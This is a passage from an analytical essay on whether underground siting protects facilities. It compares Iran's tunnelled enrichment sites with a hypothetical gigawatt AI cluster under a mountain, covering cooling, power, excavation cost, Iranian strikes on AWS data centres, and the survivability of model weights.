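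The remaining option is to send soldiers. In March 2026 The Jerusalem Post noted that foreign media were widely covering the idea that special forces might seize Iran's enriched uranium or dilute it on site, though nobody had announced such a raid. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led American operations in the Middle East, thought the United States had people trained for the job but stressed that the sites were hundreds of miles inland.

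Israel has carried out a similar raid on a smaller scale. In September 2024 its soldiers destroyed an underground missile factory in Syria in a single night. A raid on a sealed Iranian tunnel would take much longer. The raiders would have to bring earth-moving machines and operators, then protect them for days or perhaps weeks within range of Iranian artillery and drones. The United States faced some of these risks in April 2026, when it lost several more aircraft and helicopters while rescuing the crew of an F-15E that had gone down in Iran.

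A raid on Pickaxe could be quicker if the western entrances were still open, but Iran would probably defend the site more heavily than the Syrian factory. A raid would also be a great risk for halls that might be empty. Much of the 60% stockpile is probably at Isfahan, which makes it a better target, but Iran has made it much harder to enter. So the soil has probably done more to prevent a raid than to protect the halls from bombs, which could not reach them anyway.

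### Digging against bombs

Neither side has worked quickly. Iran began Pickaxe in late 2020 and was still building in the summer of 2026. Fordow took about five years from the start of construction to the first enrichment. The Pentagon took nine years from the first work on the MOP to a favourable assessment by its own test office. No public figure exists for Pickaxe's cost, so the two sides' spending can't be compared directly.

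It is easier to add rock above a tunnel than to make a bomb penetrate deeper. Under a 30-degree slope, extending a level tunnel another 100 metres into the mountain adds 58 metres of rock overhead, as long as the slope keeps rising. By Young's penetration equation, a bomb with the MOP's width and speed would have to weigh about 2.7 times as much to go twice as deep. That is roughly 81,000 pounds, more than the combined weight of the two MOPs that each B-2 carried to Iran. In strong rock, doubling the depth would add 5 metres.

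A country with a suitable mountain can probably dig deeper than any conventional bomb can reach, but its entrances remain exposed because trucks have to be able to reach them. Iran needed months to rebuild and fortify the northern portal at Isfahan, and a few cruise missiles could wreck it again in a night. Iran repaired damage fairly quickly in the summer of 2025, when nobody interfered. Repairs would be much harder if the attacker kept watching and could strike the repair crews at any time.

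The United States can attack Iran's repair crews with tolerable losses because two wars have badly weakened Iran's air defences. A state that could still shoot down the attacking aircraft and missiles would have a much better chance of keeping its tunnels open.

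## Could a large AI cluster run under a mountain?

A one-gigawatt AI cluster could run under a mountain if a river, fjord or large lake was close enough to carry away the heat. Soviet engineers removed more heat than that from inside a Siberian mountain for decades. But nobody is known to have built an underground AI cluster that large. The Lefdal mine in Norway, one of the biggest underground data centres, has 37 megawatts in operation.

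### How much power it needs

Fordow's electricity consumption isn't public, but its centrifuges allow a rough estimate. At the outputs given earlier for the IR-1 and IR-6, the machines running there in late May 2025 could do about 8,000 to 13,000 SWU a year. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, puts the electricity use of gas centrifuges at 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, about half of Holdren's figure. At 50 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, Fordow's cascades would have drawn roughly 50 to 225 kilowatts on average. The plant also needed power for fans, lights and ovens, but even ten times the upper estimate is only a little over 2 megawatts.

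The largest AI sites are much larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power each site can supply to its computing hardware. In November 2026 the leaders were Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

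A one-gigawatt cluster needs at least 4,000 times as much power as Fordow's centrifuges did, and perhaps 20,000 times. Cooling typically adds about 20% at peak for a company like Google or Amazon.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. On the surface, a data centre can release this heat into the open air. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes the rooftop cooling towers that many sites use, and lists the alternatives to open air as rivers and lakes, the ground, and nearby buildings that need heating. There is no open air underground. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011), a design for a physics laboratory in a former gold mine, had to plan for up to 27 MW of electrical equipment, and its engineers noted that all the energy would have to leave the mine in either air or water.

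The amount of air or water follows from one equation. To carry away heat at a rate $P$, a fluid must flow at

$$\dot m = \frac{P}{c\,\Delta T}$$

where $\dot m$ is the mass flow in kilograms a second, $c$ is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, and $\Delta T$ is how much warmer the fluid is when it leaves.

**Water.** For water, $c$ is 4,186 joules. Removing 1 GW with a 10-degree rise takes 23,900 kg, or about 24 cubic metres, of water a second. That would fill an Olympic swimming pool in less than two minutes, but at 2.5 metres a second it fits through a pipe 3.5 metres wide, with a second pipe to carry it out.

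A bigger temperature rise would reduce the flow needed. If water came in at 8 °C and left at 38 °C, 8 cubic metres a second would be enough. Lifting 24 cubic metres a second takes about 0.23 MW per metre of height, so a cluster 100 metres above its river could use 23 MW for pumping.

**Air.** A cubic metre of air holds very little heat. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, removing 1 GW of heat takes about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres a second, that requires intakes with a total opening of 5,500 square metres, equal to 70 round shafts each 10 metres wide. The exhaust needs another 70. Doubling the air speed would halve the number of shafts, but the fans would need much more power to overcome friction. Air cooling alone would therefore require far too many openings for a site that relies on solid rock for protection.

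**Evaporation.** A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water, which takes about 2.45 megajoules per kilogram. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way evaporates about 410 litres a second, or 13 million cubic metres a year, and the operator also has to drain some water to stop salts from building up. The evaporation is less than 2% of the flow in the first calculation, so cooling towers could suit a site without a large river. But the towers have to stand outside. Evaporating the water underground would still require about 14,000 cubic metres of air a second to carry the vapour out, if the air came in at 20 °C and half saturated and left fully saturated at 30 °C.

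A mountain's cool rock makes almost no difference to cooling a gigawatt cluster. In a report on companies shopping for bunkers, Semafor mentions that lower underground temperatures reduce the need for cooling, which may be true for a small server room.

A 1 GW cluster would release about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules of heat in a year. Warming a cubic metre of hard rock by one degree takes about 2.1 million joules, so a year's heat would warm 0.75 cubic kilometres of rock, a cube about 900 metres on each side, by 20 degrees. Each further year would require the same volume of fresh rock.

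The heat would not even get that far, because rock conducts it slowly. If the walls of a tunnel stay 20 degrees warmer than the rock was originally, the average heat that each square metre absorbs over a time $t$ is

$$\bar q = \frac{2k\,\Delta T}{\sqrt{\pi \alpha t}}$$

Here $k$ is the rock's conductivity, about 2.8 watts per metre per degree, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which heat spreads through it, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ square metres a second. Over the first year, the rock would absorb about 10 watts per square metre of wall, so absorbing a gigawatt would take 100 square kilometres of wall. A gigawatt cluster with half a square kilometre of wall would lose about 5 MW to the rock, or 0.5% of its heat, and less each year as the rock warmed.

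The rock around an enrichment plant like Fordow, unlike the rock around a large AI cluster, can absorb a useful share of the heat. At the same rate, a load of 100 kilowatts needs only about 10,000 square metres of wall, roughly the surface of a single hall 150 metres long, 20 metres wide and 10 metres high.

An underground reservoir could store the heat for a while. A million cubic metres of water would absorb 23 hours of the cluster's heat if it warmed by 20 degrees. That could cover an interruption, but the heat would eventually have to go outside.

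In practice, a gigawatt cluster must send its heat out in water. It can discharge the heat into a river or the sea, or circulate the water through towers and fans on the surface, as deep mines commonly do. *Future avenues for precision oscillation measurements with compact movable reactors* (2026), a proposal for putting a small reactor near an underground neutrino detector in China, concludes that surface cooling would probably be necessary even for 10 to 20 MW of heat. At a gigawatt, the surface equipment would cover a large area, and an attacker could see it.

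### Room for the racks

Data centres keep their computers in cabinets called racks. The more power each rack can take, the fewer racks a cluster needs. The table is based on an assumed 5 square metres of floor per rack, including aisles. Lefdal offers the first and last power densities per rack in the table, and the middle one is roughly what Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks of 2025 draw.

| Power per rack | Cooling | Racks for 1 GW | Floor for the racks |
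|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | Air | 20,000 | 100,000 m² |
| 130 kW | Liquid | 7,700 | 38,000 m² |
| 300 kW | Liquid | 3,300 | 17,000 m² |

The racks take up only part of the space, so the halls Lefdal builds are a better guide to the total. *Data mining* (2025), an account of a visit to the mine by the data-centre trade publication DCD, describes a standard hall as 12 metres high, with up to 800 square metres of computer floor on each storey and a supply of 10 to 15 MW. A gigawatt would fill 67 to 100 of these halls, with a total volume of 640,000 to 960,000 cubic metres. The cluster also needs roads, transformers, batteries, heat exchangers and space around the buildings. If these triple the volume, the owner has to dig out 2 to 3 million cubic metres, equal to about 8 kilometres of tunnel 20 metres wide and 15 metres high.

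This is a big excavation, but people have dug bigger ones, and some of the space already exists. Baxtel reports that the Lefdal mine has 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls, most of it still empty. A three-storey hall of 2,400 square metres takes 10 to 15 MW, so at that density the whole mine could hold as much as 500 to 750 MW.

Heat is the tighter limit. Replacing 50-kilowatt racks with 300-kilowatt ones cuts their floor area by five sixths but doesn't reduce the heat. How much digging the cooling requires depends almost entirely on whether there is water nearby. Two water tunnels a kilometre long would add about 20,000 cubic metres to the excavation. Air cooling would need shafts through 80 metres of rock, which would add nearly 900,000 cubic metres, about as much as the data halls.

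Lefdal has plenty of cold water and room, but electricity limits its capacity. Mats Andersson, its chief commercial officer, said this when Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* asked how much a mountain could hold.

### The data centres already underground

Lefdal is the best evidence for what works because it was designed for powerful computers. It opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine beside a deep fjord. Its main computer floor is 60 metres below sea level and about 700 metres inside the mountain. Fjord water at 8 °C cools a separate loop of fresh water through heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each. Twelve exchangers can remove 90 MW, so a gigawatt would take 134. According to ABB, which supplied the electrical equipment, the site's low position saves energy because it doesn't need large pumps to lift seawater to the exchangers.

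Published figures for its size differ. DCD gave 80 MW as the capacity in use in 2025. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that has agreed to buy a majority stake, gives 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction for customers who have signed contracts. Those add up to 80 MW, so DCD's figure probably included unfinished halls. The operator plans a total of 400 MW across three levels.

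The mine's 37 MW of ordinary computing has little in common with a modern AI site. For example, Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, which is housed there, has 304 Nvidia chips and uses 219 kilowatts, close to the upper estimate for Fordow's centrifuges.

The operator has also put its new transformers in separate halls inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, as Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reported. But the power still comes from outside, through the regional 132-kilovolt network.

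Green Mountain, another Norwegian company, runs a data centre of up to 25 MW in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. It also uses a fjord for cooling, and it has three independent connections to the grid. Both Norwegian sites reused existing underground space next to very cold water.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, dug much of the space for its data centre in Guizhou province, which combines new tunnels with natural caves in a hill 100 metres high. The site has five entrances about 15 metres tall (DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*). The tunnels have more than 30,000 square metres of floor. Only 50,000 of the 300,000 servers the site can hold are inside the hill, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). Tencent doesn't appear to have published the site's power use, but if an ordinary server draws 300 to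 500 watts, the 50,000 in the tunnels would need 15 to 25 MW.

Converted bunkers are mostly smaller, and their owners sell safe storage more than computing power. DCD's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025) traces the business to the mid-1990s, when firms began buying Cold War shelters in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain. Stockholm's Pionen, 30 metres underground, was built as a civil defence shelter in 1943. Iron Mountain rents out about 31,000 square metres of data-centre space in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Storing files takes far less electricity than training a model, so these sites provide little evidence about whether a gigawatt cluster could run underground.

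Interest in underground data centres has grown since drones hit several Amazon data centres. But *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes bunkers as an expensive solution that doesn't suit every customer or region, and notes that most occupy existing caves, mines or shelters. Builders of new bunkers told Semafor about inquiries and plans but cited no finished projects.

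### Six gigawatts inside a Siberian mountain

The Soviet Union solved the heat problem on a much larger scale. In 1950 Stalin approved a plutonium plant on the bank of the Yenisei river at Krasnoyarsk-26, now Zheleznogorsk. The builders put three reactors inside the mountain to protect them from an American nuclear attack. Rosatom's *Plant inside the Mountain* (2020) quotes the planners' reasons for choosing the site, including its distance from enemy air bases, 200 to 230 metres of rock above the highest buildings, and enough water in the Yenisei.

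Each reactor was designed to produce 1,450 MW of heat, and engineers later raised this to 2,000 MW, according to Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011). Three of them at full power produced 6,000 MW. They didn't always run that hard, and by the time of von Hippel and Bunn's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, the surviving reactor was licensed for at most 1,600 MW. But even at the original design power, three reactors would produce more than 4,000 MW of heat underground. The first reactor ran from 1958 to 1992.

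Water did nearly all of this work. Cochran, Norris and Bukharin (1995), in *Making the Russian Bomb*, describe how the first two reactors took water from the Yenisei, passed it directly over the fuel channels and returned it to the river. The ventilation system was enormous as well, moving 5.5 million cubic metres of air an hour, or about 1,500 a second. With a 15-degree rise, that much air would remove only 28 MW, less than 0.5% of the reactors' heat. (Other accounts of the fans differ. Nuclear Engineering International gives a capacity of about 1 million cubic metres an hour, which may refer to each fan.)

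Reactors do have an advantage over chips, because their cooling water can get much hotter. Diakov's figures for an earlier Soviet reactor, 7,000 cubic metres of water an hour at about 600 MW, imply a rise of about 74 degrees. If the mountain reactors heated their water as much, the three together needed about 19 cubic metres a second. A gigawatt of chips needs 24 cubic metres a second with a 10-degree rise. The reactors' six gigawatts therefore overstates the size of cluster that the same flow could cool, but the Soviet Union still moved about as much water in and out of a mountain as a one-gigawatt cluster needs, using 1950s technology.

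Hot water is also easier to use than lukewarm water. The third reactor, ADE-2, sent over 400 MW of heat to warm the underground plant and the neighbouring town. Lefdal hopes to reuse 20 to 25% of its heat to warm a salmon hatchery. A cluster releasing a gigawatt of heat in lukewarm water would need many such hatcheries, or a river, to absorb it.

### Cost and time

Digging would probably add a fairly small share to the cost of an AI cluster, because the chips and equipment are so expensive. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) puts a 92 MW surface site at $3.5 billion including the chips, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) puts a 42 MW one at $1.6 billion. Both work out to about $38 million per megawatt, or $38 billion for a gigawatt.

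Nobody seems to have published a price for a new cavern of this size. At $1,000 per cubic metre, a deliberately high assumption, digging out 3 million cubic metres would cost $3 billion, or 8% of the total. Reusing a mine may save money. Andersson told Capacity that Lefdal spends only 40 to 50% of what an above-ground data centre costs to build. He has an interest in saying so, and the comparison presumably leaves out the computers. But the claim is believable because a mine already has walls, a roof and an access road. Semafor reports that one bunker builder's prices for a data centre with living quarters start at $45 million, which would buy little more than a megawatt of AI cluster on the surface.

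Time is a bigger problem:

| Project | From start to operation |
|---|---|
| New customer hall in the Lefdal mine | About 1 year after signing |
| Largest surface AI sites | Under 2 years |
| Fordow | About 5 years |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Begun in late 2020, unfinished in summer 2026 |
| Zheleznogorsk, first reactor | 8 years after approval |

The figure for surface sites comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). The three secret projects are imperfect guides, since Iran had to dig discreetly and under sanctions, and a reactor is harder to build than a data hall. Zheleznogorsk also used prison labour, which no company could or should do. Cochran and colleagues report that more than 65,000 prisoners dug there, and that the excavation eventually reached about 7 million cubic metres. Modern machines and a large budget would make the work faster, but excavating 3 million cubic metres in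 two years would still mean removing more than 4,000 cubic metres of solid rock every day, and racks could be installed in the last hall only after it was dug.

Competitors would keep building during a delay like that. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for three years, the largest capacity would grow about 35-fold. Much of the growth comes from better chips, which an underground site could also install, but its power supply, water tunnels and halls would be harder to enlarge.

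Chips also wear out or become outdated quickly. DCD gives the life of a typical supercomputer as five to seven years, so a sensible owner wouldn't buy chips before the digging started, because they could lose most of their useful life during construction. The cavern can last for many generations of chips, and Lefdal signs contracts for 15 years or more on that basis. But it has to guess what future machines will look like. Andersson expects to be moving units 6 metres long and weighing about 16 tonnes within a few years, and the company is already planning wider doors and stronger floors.

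An owner can shorten the wait by opening the first halls while digging continues, or by starting with an existing mine. Either would help a government that wants some protected computing soon, but a government trying to build the world's largest cluster would still finish later than a rival that builds on flat land.

### Making the electricity inside

A gigawatt cluster that wanted to do without the grid would need a major power station, and most kinds make the heat problem worse.

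Diesel generators are the simplest option but the least practical. At 40% efficiency, they would burn about 6,000 cubic metres of fuel a day, so a month's supply would take up 180,000 cubic metres. They would also need more than 1,000 cubic metres of air a second for combustion alone, which is close to the total ventilation airflow at Zheleznogorsk. Generators make sense for keeping pumps, lights and a small part of the cluster running during a power cut.

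A nuclear reactor needs no air for combustion and can run for a year or more on one load of fuel. The ADE-2 reactor, which began operating in 1963, supplied heat and electricity from inside the mountain until 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*. It produced 150 to 200 MW of electricity, so a gigawatt would have taken at least five such reactors. The plant also had a fossil-fuelled station nearby on the surface for backup power.

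A modern reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one supplying 1 GW would release about 2 GW of waste heat. The chips would turn the electricity into another gigawatt of heat. Removing all 3 GW from the mountain would take 72 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees. A reactor inside the mountain would therefore remove the need for a power line but triple the cooling water needed. It would also take years to build and license, and an accident or attack could contaminate the site. Putting the reactor outside would keep its waste heat out of the mountain, but the cluster would again depend on a surface power station.

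Hydropower fits much better. Many hydroelectric stations already have their turbines in rock caverns, and they waste little energy as heat. The water that drives the turbines can also cool the chips. If it falls a height $H$ and the turbines capture a fraction $\eta$ of its energy, using all of the electricity in the cluster and returning the heat to the same water warms it by

$$\Delta T = \frac{g\,H\,\eta}{c}$$

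where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a fall of 400 metres and an efficiency of 90%, the water warms by about 0.8 degrees, whatever the size of the station. A gigawatt would need about 280 cubic metres a second, the flow of a substantial river. Few mountains have that much water and that much height together. Those that do could house the turbines, the chips and the cooling system in the same rock, but the dam and the reservoir would still be outside.

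## What would burial protect an AI cluster against?

Burying an AI cluster would protect its chips well against drones and missiles, and against conventional bombs from any country except perhaps the United States. It would do less to keep the cluster running, because electricity and cooling water would have to come from outside. It would do almost nothing to stop a hacker. The best evidence on how an attack affects a data centre comes from Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, ordinary surface buildings that Iran attacked in March 2026.

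### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, "objects" hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The data centre belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Firefighters shut off the mains power and generators, according to the AWS notice in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. A day later AWS blamed drones. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reported that drones had hit two AWS sites in the UAE directly and that another had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and the water used on the fires did further damage at some sites.

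Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region lost service. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes were believed to be the first deliberate bombing of data centres in a war. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to expose how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks, but there was no public evidence that the strikes interrupted any of it.

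AWS had planned for the loss of a site. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can back each other up. According to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*, the zones are far enough apart that one natural disaster is unlikely to hit two of them, but within 100 km of each other. Short distances let them keep matching copies of data with little delay. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that losing two zones broke the standard recovery plans.

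Those plans treat failures as unrelated accidents. If each zone had a 1% chance of being down on a given day, two particular zones would be down together on one day in 10,000. An enemy can choose to hit both, so the probabilities no longer multiply. Placing the zones 100 km apart gives little protection against a drone that can cross the Gulf.

AWS told customers on 2 March to move important data out of the UAE, The Stack reported. Red Hat, which has services in the region, advised restoring from remote backups, ideally in Europe, in its notice *AWS Outage* (2026). Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In July, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed to have hit the hub with cruise missiles.

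On 15 September AWS gave up trying to restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said in a notice that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

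In March AWS reported damage to one facility in Bahrain, but by September it was describing damage across several zones there. Attacks after the first drones, including the July missiles, may have caused much of this damage. By September, AWS's list of affected zones also included the UAE zone it had called normal in March.

An Iranian attack in April also damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, as Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for the Modern War Institute. Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video's map placed the site near an air base that hosts American troops. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center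 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

According to the same report, the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites and is considering building some of them underground. It is also adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first phase is expected to go ahead at its current site with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

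Officials are considering mountain sites only for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. That is sensible, because storing data takes little power and a small hall in the UAE's northern mountains could hold it. Cooling a gigawatt of chips in the same place would take a great deal of warm seawater.

### Drones and small missiles

A few metres of rock or thick concrete should keep a small drone's explosion away from the servers, so a mountain is far more protection than necessary. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, says the physical security of AWS sites is designed mainly to keep out intruders. Cheaper measures than burial could have prevented much of what happened to AWS. An owner can put walls and roofs around power equipment, and divide a building so that a fire in one part does not force firefighters to switch off the rest. These measures also work at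 existing sites, whereas burial is only practical for new ones.

Air defence is the other alternative to burial. Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that a data centre is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant. Gulf states have long defended those, so he wants them to defend data centres too. His argument is good on cost, because one defence system can protect many sites. But the system has to stop nearly every drone in every attack, and in March drones hit two of Amazon's sites in the UAE despite the country's sophisticated defences.

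In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, estimates that a new underground data centre in the United States would cost more than $2,000 a square foot, twice the price of one on the surface. He says it would take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Doubling the price of the building would put off most owners of ordinary data centres.

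The extra cost matters much less for AI, because the contents cost so much more than the building. At the prices and rack densities in the previous section, a cluster costs about $90,000 per square foot of rack floor. If racks and their aisles took up only a fifth of the building, Hall's extra $1,000 a square foot would add about 5% to the cluster's cost.

A buried cluster still needs transformers, pumps or cooling towers outside, and a drone can wreck them. Spending money to protect this equipment would do more against drones than spending it on digging.

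### Cruise and ballistic missiles

A larger missile can carry half a tonne of explosive. Strengthening an ordinary roof gives little protection against that, but fairly shallow burial in rock is effective. By the penetration equation used earlier for the MOP, a half-tonne warhead half a metre wide, hitting the ground at 1,000 metres a second, would go about 3 metres into strong rock or 5.5 metres into weak rock, even if it stayed intact. By the rule from nuclear testing, half a tonne of TNT damages hard rock out to about 8 metres. A hall under 20 or 30 metres of sound rock would therefore be fairly safe, unless many missiles hit the same spot.

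That is about a third of the rock above Fordow. An owner who worries only about missiles can use a hillside or a shallow mine instead of a mountain like Iran's. This opens up many more sites, including some close to water.

Interceptors can stop some missiles, as the UAE showed during the war, but an attacker can fire more missiles than the defender has interceptors ready. Spreading the chips over several sites also helps, since the attacker must then hit all of them. This works well for running finished models, which each site can do independently, but training one very large model across distant sites is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results.

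Burial makes the most sense for owners in the UAE's position. Iran has many missiles and drones but no bomber that could threaten a deep hall, so a modest depth of rock would protect the chips from Iranian strikes.

### Heavy penetrating bombs

A surface building has no defence of its own against a modern air force. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, as saying there is "a minimal number of things" an operator can do about a bomb from an F-16. No cheaper form of hardening protects against bombing nearly as well as burial.

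The MOP is the only conventional bomb publicly known to have a chance against a facility as deep as Fordow, and even the United States relied on shafts that Iran had dug. An AI cluster would probably need fewer wide air shafts than its size suggests, because water would carry away nearly all of its heat. Its air passages could be fairly narrow, with bends and blast doors, but it would need large water tunnels.

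The value of this protection depends on who owns the cluster. If the owner is Chinese, the obvious attacker is the United States, which has the most capable bunker-buster. No rival of the United States is publicly known to have both a comparable bomb and an aircraft that could carry it to the American interior. Vogt and Kollars think location alone protects data centres in large countries from all but the most aggressive attacks. American companies would therefore gain little from burying clusters 80 metres deep, except some protection against nuclear attack, and a large enough nuclear weapon could still reach them.

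Air defence is more useful against bunker-busters than against drones, because few aircraft can carry a bomb this heavy and they have to fly close to the target. Iran didn't fire on the B-2s at Fordow because Israel had spent nine days attacking its defences. A defender that can still threaten the bombers may protect a hall better than another 50 metres of rock would.

### Hackers and insiders

Burial would not protect a cluster against malware, which arrives through network cables or on equipment that someone carries in. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, even though the plant's main halls were underground.

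AI clusters have similar weak points in the systems that run the building. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that few people think about the controls for cooling, fire suppression and access, although compromising them could shut down all the computers. The remedies are mostly organisational, such as keeping those controls off the internet and requiring two people to make dangerous changes, and they cost about the same above or below ground.

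Burial helps slightly against insiders and thieves, because a site with two or three entrances is easier to guard than a campus of several square kilometres. But the people who maintain the pumps and racks must still enter every day, and if one of them started a fire, it would be harder to fight in a tunnel. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a trade association, more than half of data-centre professionals named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure.

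An owner can also disconnect a training cluster from the internet, which makes remote attacks and theft much harder. This does not require burying the cluster, but it is not possible for one that serves the public.

### Why an owner might still want the rock

Burial means that an attack must be much larger to reach the chips themselves. Iran disrupted Amazon's business in two countries with a few drones. The United States needed more than 125 aircraft and years of preparation to attack Fordow and Natanz. A militia, a small state or a government that wants to deny responsibility could not mount an attack on that scale.

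The chips also account for most of the owner's spending. Zabelin (2026), in *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*, puts the average cost of building a data centre in 2025 at about $10.7 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. Epoch AI's figures for Norwegian AI sites work out at about $38 million per megawatt with the computers included. The two figures come from different kinds of site, but they suggest that roughly 70% of the money goes into chips and other computing equipment. If that equipment were inside a mountain, it could survive an attack that wrecked everything outside.

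Burial would also make it harder for the attacker to learn whether it had succeeded. AWS published a rough account of its damage within two days of the first strike, but outsiders still did not know the state of Fordow's halls more than a year after the bombing. A government that owns a buried cluster can keep quiet about how many chips survived, leaving the attacker unable to plan around the loss.

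This last advantage is weaker for a cluster than it was for Fordow. Fordow's centrifuges needed so little power that their activity was hard to see from outside. A gigawatt cluster warms a river or runs large cooling towers, and satellites can detect that heat. If the cluster serves customers, they will notice when it stops. An attacker would know fairly soon whether the cluster was working, but might not know whether the chips were broken or switched off.

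### Can the owner keep it running?

The best argument against burial is that an attacker can stop a buried cluster without striking the mountain. According to Zabelin, damage to power delivery, cooling or fibre connections can disable a site even if its servers are untouched, and replacing high-voltage transformers can take months. Many of the substations and cables are outside the guarded campus and may be easier to disrupt than the data centre. Fordow's links to the surface were small enough for generators inside the mountain to replace some of them. A gigawatt cluster needs thousands of times as much power, as well as huge volumes of water, and it earns nothing while they are cut off.

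Defenders of burial would answer with on-site generation, spare parts and fast repairs. On-site generation is impractical for a whole gigawatt, as the previous section found, but much more practical for a small part of the cluster. Running 1% of a gigawatt cluster, or 10 MW, would take about 60 cubic metres of diesel a day. A month's supply, 1,800 cubic metres, would fit in one modest cavern. A million cubic metres of stored water could absorb the heat from the chips and generators for over five weeks.

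Ten megawatts is enough for about 75 racks, or more than 5,000 modern chips. A government could use them to keep existing models available to its armed forces and ministries, but not to keep training the largest new ones. A cluster of this size is therefore a good answer to the objection if the aim is to preserve essential services in a war, but not if the aim is to stay ahead in AI.

The owner can store spare transformers and pumps inside the mountain, as the Lefdal mine already does with some of its working transformers. These spares are cheap compared with the chips, and they would cut a delay of many months to weeks, provided the roads, pipes and power lines could also be repaired. They would not help much if the enemy had destroyed the power station or the regional grid.

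How quickly a buried site can be repaired depends on whether the attacker keeps striking. Iran repaired Fordow's main road within days when nobody interfered, but at Isfahan the United States can strike any crew that tries to reopen the tunnels. A buried cluster could probably recover from a single raid in weeks. In a long war, it would stay shut if the enemy air force could keep bombing it, unless the owner's air defences could protect the repair crews.

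### What would be left afterwards

Most of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes, but the plants stopped working. Similarly, an attack on an AI cluster could stop the chips from working while the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, survive. The weights are small and easy to move, like the uranium. The chips, like the centrifuges, are numerous, expensive and useful only while they have power and cooling.

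| | Uranium enriched to 60% | Model weights | Centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 40 small cylinders | A few terabytes | Thousands of machines | Thousands of racks for 1 GW |
| Can the owner copy it? | No | Yes, in minutes or hours | No | No |
| Effect of a sudden blackout | None | None if there is a copy | May destroy them | Most should restart |
| Effect of a year unused | None | None, but rivals may overtake the model | Possible deterioration | Lose much of their value |

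Bombing a cluster is a very poor way to take a finished model away from its owner, because the weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection can send anywhere in under half an hour. Iran had to guess which tunnel was safest for its uranium, but a company can keep its weights in several countries at once if it makes the copies beforehand. AWS's customers permanently lost only data that they had kept solely in the affected places, and the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that storing copies in other regions is the cheapest way to protect data.

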